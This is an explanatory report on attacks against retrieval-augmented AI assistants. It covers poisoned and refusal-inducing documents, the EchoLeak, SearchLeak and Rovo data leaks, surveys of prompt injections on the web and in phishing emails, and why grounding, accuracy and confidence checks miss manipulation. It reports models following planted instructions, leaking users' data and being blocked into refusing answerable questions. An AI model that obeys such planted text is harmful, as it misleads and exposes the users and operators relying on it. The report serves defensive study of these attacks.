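Fasolino also tested the model without the altered passages. It answered 83.7% of questions correctly with no documents and 77.6% with clean ones. When given three true passages about something else, it followed the operator's instruction to answer only from the context and declined all 147 questions, although it could clearly have answered many of them without documents. Such instructions are common in RAG, and GOV.UK Chat uses a similar one. They reduce made-up answers, but they also stop the model from using what it learned in training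 to contradict a false passage.

### Documents that cause refusal

Many of the lost answers in Fasolino's experiment became refusals by accident. Shafran and colleagues caused refusals deliberately, using a single "blocker" document that makes the system decline one particular question. The system might say that it lacks information, that an answer could be harmful or that it can't give out misleading information. The researchers suggest that a business could use this to keep bad reviews out of an AI-generated summary, or a person could use it to hide news reports about themselves. A landlord might likewise want to stop the charity's assistant from answering questions about the landlord's repair record.

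Their main method produces a blocker document that contains no instruction to the model. They tested it on six open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, with questions from Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, and counted only questions that the system had answered before the attack. The blocker stopped between 28% and 73% of those answers, depending on the model and the set-up. The retriever selected the blocker for its target question more than 97% of the time and never for any other question. A single blocker could override the four other documents in the context, which were genuine and contained relevant information.

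This attacker needs more access than the one in PoisonedRAG. Besides knowing the wording of the question, the attacker has to query the system many times and edit the document in response. The charity indexes its inbox once a night, so each attempt on its assistant would take a day. A blocker made for one of the six models worked on another at most 19% of the time. In a test of ten questions per model, blockers made directly for each model stopped 30% of answers from GPT-4o-mini, 10% from GPT-4o and 30% from Gemini 1.5 Flash. All of these models are now old, and ten questions are too few to rank them.

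Adding more correct documents also helps here. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, three attacks designed to make the system refuse to answer succeeded on 59% to 87% of Natural Questions items. After the researchers added five correct texts for each question, the attacks succeeded on 1% to 5%.

A planted document that makes a model refuse to answer can be harder to notice than one that makes it answer falsely, because a refusal contains no claim to check. Shafran and colleagues also note that models often decline ordinary questions, so one more refusal does not stand out. They found that models with higher scores on an existing safety benchmark tended to be easier to block. They attribute this to such benchmarks partly rewarding a reluctance to answer, which these documents exploit. An operator who chose the model with the best safety score could therefore end up with the one that is easiest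 to block.

### Health and benefits advice

Neither PoisonedRAG nor Yin and colleagues' study tested advice that people act on when their health or income is at stake. PoisonedRAG mentions healthcare, finance and law as areas of concern but used general factual questions. Yin and colleagues leave healthcare and finance to future work and warn that attacks might survive at different rates there.

Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) fill part of the gap for health in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*. They asked the model whether treatments work, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy, and gave it one web page at a time, which human assessors had judged helpful or harmful. They then checked whether its answer agreed with the medical consensus. On a set of 27 neutrally worded questions about general treatments, GPT-5 agreed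 with the consensus 81.6% of the time with no web page, 98.7% with a helpful one and 43.4% with a harmful one.

A single harmful page cut the model's accuracy roughly in half, on a subject where developers train models to resist misinformation. Most of these harmful pages were ordinary web misinformation that nobody had planted to attack a RAG system. In the same experiments, documents that a language model had written from scratch to support the wrong answer did more damage. The models were more accurate when the context also contained helpful documents, as Zhang and colleagues also found for general questions.

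The user's wording also affected the answer. When the question assumed the wrong answer, GPT-5's agreement with the consensus fell from 81.6% to 66.7%, even without a document. Someone who hears a false claim from a neighbour and asks the assistant to explain it is therefore less likely to get the consensus answer.

Amirshahi and colleagues assumed that the system had already retrieved the document, so their figures correspond to the last term of the formula and would be lower for a complete system. Their questions also have settled answers that may appear many times in the model's training data. Benefits questions often lack this protection against a planted document. The closing date of a hardship fund, for example, changes from year to year, is probably not in the training data, and may appear in only one place among the council's publications. Fasolino also asked about well-known facts,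 and he says that his design does not allow him to predict how a model would handle facts outside its training data.

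## What has been found in deployed products and on the open web?

Researchers have made widely used assistants leak private data by planting text for them to process. People have also put text meant to manipulate AI models on thousands of web pages and in phishing emails. There is much less evidence that any of this has harmed anyone. A successful test shows that a product has a flaw. Manipulative text on a real website or in a real email is an attempt, whether or not it works. A confirmed victim is a person or organisation known to have lost data or money, or to have acted on a manipulated answer.

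### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes it as a RAG system that draws on a user's mailbox, files, internal websites and chat history. Anyone who knows an employee's email address can therefore add a document to the corpus by sending an email, just as a stranger can by writing to the housing charity's inbox.

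In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, a startup that sells protection for AI systems, found that a single email could make Microsoft Copilot send private data to an outsider. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that the team had spent about three months figuring out how Copilot works.

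*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack in which someone sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If the employee later asks Copilot a question and the retriever selects that email, Copilot follows the instructions and puts sensitive details from its context into the answer. The employee's software sends those details to the attacker while displaying the answer, which doesn't mention the email. Researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or follow a link, although she does have to use Copilot.

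According to Aim Security's Q&A page *EchoLeak*, the attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history, documents Copilot had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. Copilot can reach only the files that the employee is allowed to open, but this restriction gave no protection because Copilot used the employee's permissions to carry out a stranger's request, a flaw known as the confused deputy problem.

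Microsoft had put protections at several points, and four of them failed:

- a guard that looks for injected instructions in incoming content;
- a filter that removes external links from answers;
- a filter that removes external images from answers;
- a browser rule that limits which websites the page can load content from.

The guard was meant to stop the email from influencing the model, and the other three defenses to stop data from leaving if it did. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that Microsoft had tried to block such attacks at several points but failed "because AI is so unpredictable and the attack surface is so big".

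GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists two scores that rate the flaw's severity out of 10, but not how likely an attack is. Microsoft gave it 9.3 (critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Both scores assume that an attacker needs no account and no action from the user, and that the loss of confidentiality is serious. Microsoft also judged that the damage could extend beyond the faulty component and that an attacker could alter some data.

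Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried to fix it in April, found further problems in May and finished the fix that month. The fix was on Microsoft's own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim published the details on 11 June. Gruss thought the delay was "on the (very) high side" and attributed it partly to the problem being new, which meant it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them.

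Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected any customers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded exploitation as "none" three days after the disclosure, and Reddy and Gujral also report no evidence of attacks in the wild. It is therefore reasonable to think that nobody used EchoLeak, but most of the evidence comes from Microsoft, which had the server records but also an interest in there having been no attacks. Employees could have supplied little evidence, because the attack gave them no visible sign that data had left.

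EchoLeak is a demonstrated flaw with no known victim. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of someone "weaponizing" a prompt injection to extract data from a production system, but Aim's researchers, not attackers, extracted the data. On its page, Aim tells organisations that they were very likely "at risk" because of Copilot's default settings, and it recommends its own product as protection. Microsoft's fix and its severity score of 9.3 independently confirm the flaw, but not Aim's broader claim that existing guards in general cannot stop such attacks.

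### Copilot again, and Atlassian Rovo

A year later, another security company, Varonis, reported a different way to make Copilot leak data. *SearchLeak* (15 June 2026) concerns Copilot Enterprise Search, which finds emails, meetings and files within an organisation. Varonis, which sells data protection, showed that an employee who clicked one link to a genuine Microsoft address could lose data to an attacker. In the demonstration, Copilot searched the employee's mailbox and the researchers received the title of an email. A title alone can be useful to an attacker because many services put login codes in it. Varonis says calendar details and internal files are also at risk.

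In this case, the instructions arrived in the link, not in a planted document, so cleaning the corpus would not have prevented the attack. Two of the three weaknesses were long-known types of web security bug, and the third let text in a link act as an instruction to the model. The browser rule that failed in EchoLeak also failed here. Varonis had earlier found the same injection method in the consumer version of Copilot and was surprised that it also worked in the business version, which should have had stronger protection.

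Microsoft rated the flaw critical. According to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824*, Microsoft fixed it on its servers in early June, before Varonis published, and administrators didn't need to do anything.

An incident database can record a demonstrated vulnerability as an actual theft. The OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) includes an AI-generated explanation of why the case belongs in its incident monitor. According to that explanation, the attack stole data, "directly causing harm through unauthorized data exfiltration". Varonis describes a demonstration and names no victim. The page carries a notice that its contents are not the OECD's official views, but anyone counting incidents from such a database would still include a theft that no one has reported.

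The other 2026 case is closer to the charity's situation, because it involves a document a user uploads. Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, works across Jira, which tracks tasks and support requests, and Confluence, which stores shared documents. In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, a user uploads a file containing hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo sends tickets and documents to the researchers' website without asking for approval. If the user reopens the chat later, it shows only ordinary suggestions about the tickets.

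PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, says that the text could also arrive in a support ticket or through another connected service. The attack also worked when an organisation had turned off web search for Rovo, because that setting left the relevant tool available. An administrator might reasonably expect the setting to stop the assistant from contacting outside websites.

PromptArmor reported the Rovo flaw to Atlassian on 23 May 2026. PromptArmor says Atlassian thanked it and assigned a case number, then sent nothing more in over two months despite several reminders. PromptArmor published while Rovo was still vulnerable, so Atlassian's customers learned of the flaw at the same time as potential attackers. Microsoft's customers learned of both Copilot flaws only after they had been repaired. Operators can't repair such a flaw themselves, but they can change how staff use the product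 until the supplier does.

PromptArmor also points to data leaks it found in five other products, including the email assistant Superhuman and the writing tool Writer. All of these findings, like EchoLeak and SearchLeak, concern stolen data. Theft may be overrepresented in such reports because researchers can easily demonstrate it by showing that the data reached their server. There is no such evidence when a planted document makes an assistant give the wrong closing date for a hardship fund.

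### Searching more than a billion web addresses

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports a search for prompt injections that people have already tried on the open web. The search covered about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This sample included 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website or server).

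Researchers compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and searched web pages for them. They found 27,860 matches, but many came from tutorials, news articles and code examples that discuss prompt injection. Two reviewers sorted the matches, grouping similar ones and inspecting the unclear ones individually. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in every 124,000.

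Khodayari and colleagues then used Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, to find material that Common Crawl's software might miss. This brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The extra cases help describe what injections look like but can't be used to estimate how common they are, because the researchers retrieved only servers that matched the phrases they searched for.

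Website operators placed 78.4% of the injections themselves. Another 20.1% were in material that a site hosts for somebody else, such as a job advert or a marketplace listing, and only 1.4% were in comments, forum posts and similar contributions from users. However, the 220 user-contributed injections in the Common Crawl sample were spread across 81 of the 285 affected hosts. If the charity indexes only sites whose owners it trusts, it avoids most injections but can still pick up one in a visitor's comment.

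Many of the injections are near-copies of each other. When similar wordings are grouped, 54 templates account for 95% of all cases. The most common template, an instruction for a model to return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times.

### What the hidden text is for

The researchers sorted the injections by apparent purpose. One injection could have several purposes, so the rows add up to more than the total.

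| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted text from reuse | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is a bot | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the model's task, with no clear further aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Improve the standing of a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
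| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Much of this is a dispute between website owners and the companies that collect their content. An owner who doesn't want AI companies to copy a page may add text to spoil the copy. That text isn't aimed at tenants or the charity, but the charity's nightly job also collects pages automatically, so it would store an instruction meant for a scraper along with the rest of the page.

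The 1,521 attempts to improve someone's standing are closer to the attacks that could mislead a non-expert user. They include 1,040 promotions of products or other content and 502 demands for a positive review. A further 542 instruct the model to cite a particular source. Almost all of these come from one host, whose pages are presented as the authority on a subject and include instructions not to trust other sources. If the charity indexed a letting agent's website with text like this, the model could favour the agent's account of a tenant's rights over the official one.

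About 87% of the injections were invisible to people viewing the page. Most of these were in places that a browser never displays, such as comments in the page's code or HTTP headers (technical notes that a server sends before the page). Headers alone contained 7,887 injections. RAG software that indexes only the text of a page would discard injections in these places, so the total overstates how many would reach a typical corpus.

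Another 4,608 injections were in the displayed part of the page's code. When the researchers loaded those pages in January 2026, only 236 of the injections were visible, while 2,703 were present but hidden and 1,583 were gone. A member of the charity's staff who checked a web page before adding it would have almost no chance of noticing such text.

Injections also tend to stay in place. When the researchers checked archived copies of the affected Common Crawl pages from a year earlier, about two-thirds already contained an injection. Injection rates were lower among the 10,000 most popular websites and highest among those ranked between 100,000 and one million. Local organisations' websites, which the charity needs for information about its area, are unlikely to be among the most popular.

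### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether these injections work. They chose 100 different ones, prepared each page in four formats and asked 13 models to summarise it, for a total of 5,200 trials. They checked every response by hand and found that the models followed the injection in 81 trials (1.6%).

| What the model received | Followed the injection | Failed with an error |
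|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The page's HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| The full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The code and the full response were often too long for the model, which then failed before writing anything and so couldn't follow an injection. The low figures in the last two rows therefore don't show that those formats are safe.

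Small models given plain text followed 8% of injections, the highest rate. The other groups of models followed between 2.4% and 3.4% of injections in plain text. The researchers think plain text is riskier because the conversion removes the signs that a passage was hidden, so the model receives it as ordinary content. This matters for RAG because indexing software usually stores passages as plain text. The conversion also deletes headers, so any of the 100 injections that came from a header could not have affected the plain-text trials. The rate for injections that reached the model may therefore be somewhat higher than 3.9%.

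The two proprietary models pointed out the injection in about a quarter of their trials, and the small models did so in fewer than 5%. In six cases, a model identified the injection and still followed it, for example by switching to German.

These rates are far below those in laboratory tests such as Zhang and colleagues', where the planted instructions aimed to produce a particular wrong answer to a particular question. Most of the web texts were generic, and many were meant for crawlers. The 8% therefore applies to the crude material already online and is little guide to what a careful attacker could achieve.

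The risk from this crude material is even lower for the charity's tenants. The researchers gave each page directly to the model, whereas the charity's system would have to retrieve the page first, and an instruction to return random numbers does not help a page match a tenant's question.

### Google's scan

Google published its own search of Common Crawl in April 2026. Its threat intelligence staff searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, used Gemini to classify the matches by intent and then had people review the results. They found many of the same things as Khodayari and colleagues, including attempts to promote a business and to drive AI systems away. They also found pranks, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone, and some instructions they considered helpful, which asked AI systems to add relevant context to their summaries of a website.

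Google uses the word "malicious" only for attempts to steal data or damage a user's computer. It found a small number of attempts to steal data and several websites with commands meant to delete a visitor's files. Most of these seemed to be pranks or experiments by individual website authors, and Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work. It saw no significant use of the more advanced methods security researchers published in 2025.

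Google reports that the number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it doesn't give the underlying count, so the rise could represent a small number of pages. The monthly archives also vary between 2 and 3 billion pages, and a larger archive would contain more malicious pages even if they were no more common. The increase is therefore weak evidence of a trend. Google also has other reasons to expect more frequent and more sophisticated attacks. AI systems can now do more, which makes them more valuable targets, and attackers can use AI to reduce their costs.

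Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* discusses Google's findings alongside a report that Forcepoint, a company that sells data protection, published the same week. One page in 124,000 was affected, and much of the injected text was not meant to harm the person using the assistant, so the article overstates the problem when it describes the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents.

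### Phishing emails addressed to assistants

The reports from autumn 2026 involve people with clearer criminal aims. On 7 October, the email security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign whose emails contained one message for the recipient and another, hidden, for the recipient's AI assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the visible email had a password-protected attachment that led to malware or the theft of login details. If the recipient overlooked the email, the hidden text could make an assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent when summarising the inbox.

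The sample Barracuda analysed came from a public-sector address and had a trusted spam score. An email like this could well pass the charity's spam filter, and staff who hear from councils every day would have little reason to question it.

Barracuda also described an invoice email containing hidden instructions for an assistant to add a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details. A CV contained hidden instructions for a recruitment system to give the candidate full marks. Barracuda did not say how many such emails it had found, and Mascellino's report names nobody who lost money or data.

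*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports a second campaign two weeks later, observed on 22 October by Sublime Security, another company that sells email protection. The emails contained invoices for about $88,000 that appeared to come from a cybersecurity company. They went mainly to financial controllers, used the names of the target organisation's founders or chief executives, and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. Invisible text in the emails addressed AI agents that summarise or act on messages.

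This was ordinary invoice fraud with a hidden message for AI assistants added. The fraudsters probably risked little by adding it, since the visible message could still deceive a person if no assistant processed the hidden one. The reports establish that criminals have started trying to manipulate assistants through email, but not that any assistant obeyed or that the hidden message made the fraud more successful.

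Counts of hidden text in email can overstate prompt injection, because the text is not always meant for an AI model. *Microsoft finds phishers using AI prompt-injection trick* (The News International, 2026) reports that Microsoft's security team searched for invisible characters that can conceal instructions from people, and detections jumped from about 21,000 messages on 8 February to more than 1.3 million the next day. The jump came from ordinary phishing emails that used the characters to get past spam filters and contained no instructions for an AI model.

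### What these searches cannot find

Both web studies began with a list of known phrases, so Khodayari and colleagues call their total a lower bound. They say they may have missed disguised instructions, new wordings and languages other than English, and they didn't examine text inside images. Common Crawl leaves out pages behind a login and most social media, and a website can show an archive a different version of a page from the one it shows an AI system.

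Knowledge poisoning needs no instruction, so the phrase lists cannot detect it, and even a complete count of injections would not include it. To identify a false closing date on a web page as poisoning, researchers would have to know the correct date and then work out whether somebody had planted the false one, made a mistake or failed to update the page.

Archives of public web pages also exclude private material, such as the email used in EchoLeak and the uploaded file used in the Rovo attack. Security companies do examine their customers' email, but Barracuda published examples without giving their frequency, and its customers are not a representative sample of organisations. The rate of one page in 124,000 therefore can't be used to estimate how many of the charity's emails contain prompt injections.

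Confirmed victims are hard to find for similar reasons. A company that loses $88,000 will notice the loss but may not know whether an assistant's summary contributed. A tenant who misses a deadline after receiving a false date may assume that she misunderstood the rules. If she did complain, the charity would receive a complaint about bad advice, and someone would have to compare the assistant's answer with the passages it retrieved to discover that an email had caused the error.

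## Why do grounding and accuracy checks miss manipulation?

A grounding check compares an answer with the passages the system retrieved. If the assistant repeats a false date from a planted email, the email supports the answer, so the answer passes. An accuracy test compares answers with the truth, but it covers a limited set of questions, usually on a corpus that nobody has tampered with. It also reports an average, so a few manipulated answers may barely change the result.

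### How software scores faithfulness

Developers rarely have a correct answer to compare each response with. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, therefore designed a set of scores that don't need one, and described them as "proxies for correctness". To measure faithfulness, a language model first splits the assistant's answer into short statements. It then reads the retrieved passages and decides whether they support each statement. The score is

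F = |V| / |S|

where |S| is the number of statements and |V| is the number that the passages support.

Suppose a tenant asks the housing charity's assistant how long she has to challenge a benefits decision. The limit is one month, but a planted web page gives it as three months, and the system retrieves that page but not the official one. The model might then write either of two answers.

| Statement | Answer that repeats the planted page | Answer that uses the model's own knowledge |
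|---|---|---|
| You can ask the department to look at the decision again | Supported | Supported |
| The time limit | "Three months": supported | "One month": not supported |
| You can ask by phone or in writing | Supported | Supported |
| You will need the date on your decision letter | Supported | Supported |
| Faithfulness | 4/4 = 1.00 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The false answer gets a perfect score, while the true one gets 0.75 because the model learned the deadline in training and no retrieved passage contains it. If the charity blocked every answer below 0.8, it would withhold the true deadline and send out the false one.

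The software is working correctly here, but its score is a good proxy for correctness only when the passages are true. If the retriever also finds the official page, the passages support both deadlines, and either answer can score 4/4.

Some tools, such as the testing program DeepEval, define faithfulness differently and look for claims that contradict the passages, not claims that lack support. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the average faithfulness score with retrieval was between 0.893 and 0.902, depending on the method. It rose to 0.978 when the passages were removed, because an answer can't contradict passages that don't exist. A refusal contradicts nothing either, so if a planted document made the assistant decline to answer, the refusal would probably score well.

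### What Microsoft, Google and Amazon say their tools measure

The three largest cloud providers all sell grounding checks that can run on every answer. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a tool that compares an answer with "grounding sources" the developer supplies. Microsoft said in a 2024 post that it trained the underlying model for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text supports another, contradicts it, or does neither.

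The tool has an optional feature, still in preview, that rewrites an unsupported claim to match the source. In one of Microsoft's examples, an answer dates the Battle of Hastings to 1065, the source has 1066, and the tool corrects the answer. The same procedure would change 1066 to 1065 if the source had the wrong year. In the benefits example, it would replace the true one-month limit with the planted three-month limit.

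Microsoft is inconsistent about what this achieves. It describes the tool as "guaranteeing that readers obtain accurate and reliable medical information", but also advises developers to check that their sources are accurate and current, and to compare historical material with trusted databases. The advice is more careful than the guarantee, which depends on developers doing those checks. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination correction tool*, Microsoft acknowledged at launch that the correction feature improves consistency with the source material but doesn't guarantee perfect accuracy.

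Google's tool uses more misleading terms. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* calls the texts that the developer submits for comparison "facts", whoever wrote them. The tool returns a support score from 0 to 1, roughly the share of claims that at least one of these texts supports. It treats each sentence as one claim and gives no credit for a sentence that is partly right. For example, an answer that correctly names the director of *Titanic* and then lists Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet as its stars scores 0.54, although Winslet was in the film.

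Google Cloud also says the score indicates "the overall accuracy of the response". A developer could easily take a high score to mean that the answer is true. But if the charity's software submitted a stranger's email as one of the "facts", an answer that copied the email's false closing date would score close to 1.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, defines grounding more precisely in *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, as whether an answer is accurate "based on the source". A separate score measures whether the answer addresses the question. The developer sets a minimum for each score, and the software can block any answer below it. In the default version, any information in the answer that isn't in the source lowers the grounding score, even if it is a reasonable inference, so the check would penalise a model for using its own knowledge to correct a planted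 document.

Developers using the AWS tool mark the retrieved passages as the grounding source, which the tool compares with the answer. AWS warns that its other filters, including the one for prompt attacks, then skip those passages unless the developer also marks them for general checking. A developer could therefore add a grounding check and leave the passages unexamined for planted instructions. The charity's office manager would have no way to notice this, because the no-code platform applies the marks.

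Microsoft sells a separate product, Prompt Shields, to look for hidden instructions in documents, so buying a grounding check does not necessarily protect an operator against planted text.

### How much manipulation an entailment check detects

*Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested a grounding check using TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose correct answers are often counterintuitive. The system answered 50 questions from a clean corpus, then the same 50 after the researchers had altered 30% of the documents. About 15 of the 100 cases in each run therefore involved an altered document.

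The researchers first checked each case only for entailment, meaning whether the retrieved documents supported the answer. This check detected none of the altered cases. Its accuracy was still 84%, because it was right about almost all the clean ones. Labelling every case clean would have scored 85%.

The faithfulness formula predicts this result, but the test's design also contributed. The NLI model gave almost the same contradiction scores to texts that disagreed and texts that covered different topics, so Giri and colleagues ignored contradictions and counted only support. A better model could make use of contradictions, but it would still find none when the answer repeats the planted document and no other passage covers the same point.

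The researchers then combined entailment with other signals in a "Trust Index":

T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P)

Here F is the entailment score, C measures how much the retrieved documents agree with each other, and P is the estimated probability that they contain planted text. The software estimates P by looking for suspicious wording and formatting, contradictions within and between documents, and documents that differ in meaning from the rest. It flags a case if T is below 0.5.

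The combined index detected some kinds of manipulation much better than others:

| Manipulation | What the researchers did to the document | Detected | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Added an order to override the original text | 100% | 80–100% |
| Contradiction | Added a statement that contradicted the original | 53.3% | 30–75% |
| Subtle change | Added false qualifications or hedges | 20% | 7–45% |
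| Swapped fact | Replaced a name or number | 0% | 0–20% |

Each run had only 15 altered cases, so one case moves the detection rate by almost seven points. Giri and colleagues treat the order of the rows as more reliable than the exact figures. When they repeated the swapped-fact test, the detection rate averaged 3.3% over two runs, or one case in 30.

The 100% detection rate doesn't predict how well the index would detect instructions worded differently, because the researchers generated the test instructions by fixed rules and the index searches for phrases of the same type. The lower figures may slightly understate detection, because a case counted as missed even if the system never retrieved the altered document. The experiment measured only whether the software flagged a case, not whether the language model repeated the false statement.

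If someone replaces "one month" with "three months" on a benefits page, nothing in the wording reveals the swapped fact. Giri and colleagues found that adjusting the weights and retrieving more documents did not help, and concluded that detecting such changes requires knowledge from outside the retrieved text.

Because the index is a weighted average, it can also hide a clear warning. P counts for only a quarter of the total, so even near-certainty that a document is planted can lower T by at most 0.25. In one of the researchers' examples, P is 0.9 but T is still 0.59, which is above the threshold. They added a multiplier that reduces T when P exceeds 0.7, which lowered T in the example to 0.43. On a mixture of all four manipulations, the multiplier raised detections from two of 15 cases to six.

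Performance also depended on which language model wrote the answers. With Llama 3.3, the full index raised no false alarms on the mixed set. With Qwen 3.5, it flagged more than 20 of the 85 clean cases, because Qwen's answers were long and hedged and the entailment check gave them lower scores. Even an opening such as "Based on the provided context" can lower the score of a correct answer. An operator who tells the assistant to word its answers cautiously, which is sensible for a benefits service, could get more false alarms.

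The results also did not carry over well to other material. On FEVER, a collection of claims for testing fact-checking software, the index was 73% accurate, again worse than labelling everything clean. Giri and colleagues also tried it on 40 rules for writing secure software. It still detected every planted instruction, but missed all the contradictions and subtle changes. It detected 58% of swapped facts, because changing a technical identifier or value made one document disagree with another. However, only 29% of the cases it flagged had been altered.

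### Accuracy tests report an average

Operators can avoid the weakness of grounding checks by testing the assistant on questions with known answers and reporting the percentage it gets right. GOV.UK Chat's score, which rose from 76% to 90%, is of this general kind. It gives a good idea of how the service handles ordinary questions.

An attacker doesn't need to lower that average. Suppose the charity tests its assistant with 500 questions and someone plants a document that corrupts the answer to one of them. The score falls by

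1 / 500 = 0.2 percentage points

For an assistant that answers about 90% of questions correctly, the 95% margin of error on a 500-question sample is roughly 2.6 points. The attack changes the score by less than a tenth of that, so nobody looking at the score would notice it.

The score falls even that far only if the test includes the targeted question. If tenants ask 5,000 different questions and the charity picks 500 of them at random, the test has a 90% chance of leaving out the one the attacker chose. An attack can also leave the other questions almost unaffected, as it did in the PoisonedRAG experiments.

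An accuracy score measures average performance and counts every test question equally. Security depends on worst-case performance, because the attacker chooses which question to target, such as the one tenants ask most often or one where a wrong answer could lead to someone losing their home. Two assistants could both score 90% even if one sometimes leaves out a detail and the other gives a fraudster's phone number to everyone who asks about eviction.

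A test also covers only the documents in the corpus when it runs. Developers usually test before launch, on documents they have prepared, whereas the charity's nightly job keeps adding new ones, including emails. Repeating the test every night would help, but only for the questions it includes.

In a repeated test, comparing individual answers is more useful than comparing total scores. If the assistant gave a deadline of one month yesterday and three months today, a list of changed answers would clearly show it, but the average score would barely move. The comparison would have to focus on dates, amounts and phone numbers, because a language model may word the same answer differently each time. It would also flag legitimate changes, such as a new benefit rate, so someone would have to review each flagged answer.

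Published research gives developers few examples to copy. Of the 128 highly cited RAG studies that Brown and colleagues reviewed, five had security as their main subject. The review ended in May 2025 and required a minimum number of citations, so it leaves out much of the recent work on planted documents. But heavily cited studies are probably the ones that influence how developers test their systems.

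### Retrieval scores and citations

Developers often test the retriever separately. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists two common measures from later versions of the Ragas scores. Context precision measures whether the relevant passages rank above the irrelevant ones. Context recall is the share of a known correct answer that the retrieved passages cover.

A planted passage can score well on precision because its author wrote it to match the question. The original Ragas measure of context relevance has the same problem because it divides the number of sentences needed to answer the question by the total number retrieved. A planted passage of three sentences about the deadline scores 3/3, while an official page that mentions the deadline in two of its ten sentences scores 2/10, even though only the official page has the right date.

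Context recall is more useful because it checks the retrieved passages against a known correct answer. If the planted page pushes the official one out of the results, the passages no longer contain the true deadline and recall falls. But if the retriever returns both pages, recall is perfect even though the false deadline is still in the prompt. Like an accuracy test, recall works only if someone has included the right question.

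*Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) uses three measures designed for security tests: whether a planted document is among the top results, how high it ranks, and how far its similarity score is above or below that of the best clean document. An operator would learn much more about an attack from these measures than from precision or recall. But they require knowing which document is planted, so they are useful in a controlled test, not for finding an unknown planted document in a live corpus.

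Another score, answer relevance, measures whether the assistant addressed the question. In Es and colleagues' version, a language model reads the answer and writes several questions that the answer could fit. The software turns these questions into vectors and averages their similarity to the vector of the user's question. The answers "one month" and "three months" would produce nearly the same questions and so get nearly the same score. The researchers state that this score does not account for factual accuracy.

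Citations are open to the same manipulation. Google Cloud's tool attaches a citation to a claim when it finds a passage that supports the claim strongly enough. The planted three-month deadline would therefore get a citation, while a correct deadline from the model's own knowledge would get none, so a user who prefers answers with sources would choose the false deadline.

The tool can, however, detect some false attributions if the developer labels each passage with its author. In Google Cloud's example, a passage from Wikipedia names Toronto as the capital of Ontario. An answer that attributes this to the government of Ontario gets a lower score than one that attributes it to Wikipedia. Such a check could help if the charity's assistant presented a date from a stranger's email as the council's announcement. But the label would have to record who actually sent the email, not the sender's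 chosen display name.

### Models can be more confident when they are wrong

Some software looks for invented answers by measuring how uncertain the model is. At each step of writing an answer, the model gives every possible next token a probability. If it gives the tokens it chooses probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its average confidence is

P_mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

A low average may mean the model is guessing. Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers, on the theory that a model tends to repeat facts it has learned and vary details it makes up.

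*When Context Bites* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted documents produce these signs of uncertainty. The researchers gave Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, questions that require combining facts from several texts. Each prompt contained five retrieved passages. For the poisoned version, the researchers replaced two of them with false passages made by PoisonedRAG's method. The model answered each question ten times.

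The model was more confident with the poisoned passages than with the clean ones, and its confidence varied less from question to question. Its ten answers were also more similar to each other. Ren and colleagues call this "blind confidence". Software that used confidence or consistency as a sign of truth would have rated the manipulated answers as more reliable than the answers based on clean passages.

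Part of the difference may come from the questions, which required the model to find and combine several facts when the passages were clean. That leaves room for uncertainty. A planted passage states the attacker's answer, so the model only has to copy it. The gap might be smaller for a simple question, such as when a fund closes. Even so, there is no reason to expect copying to lower a model's confidence.

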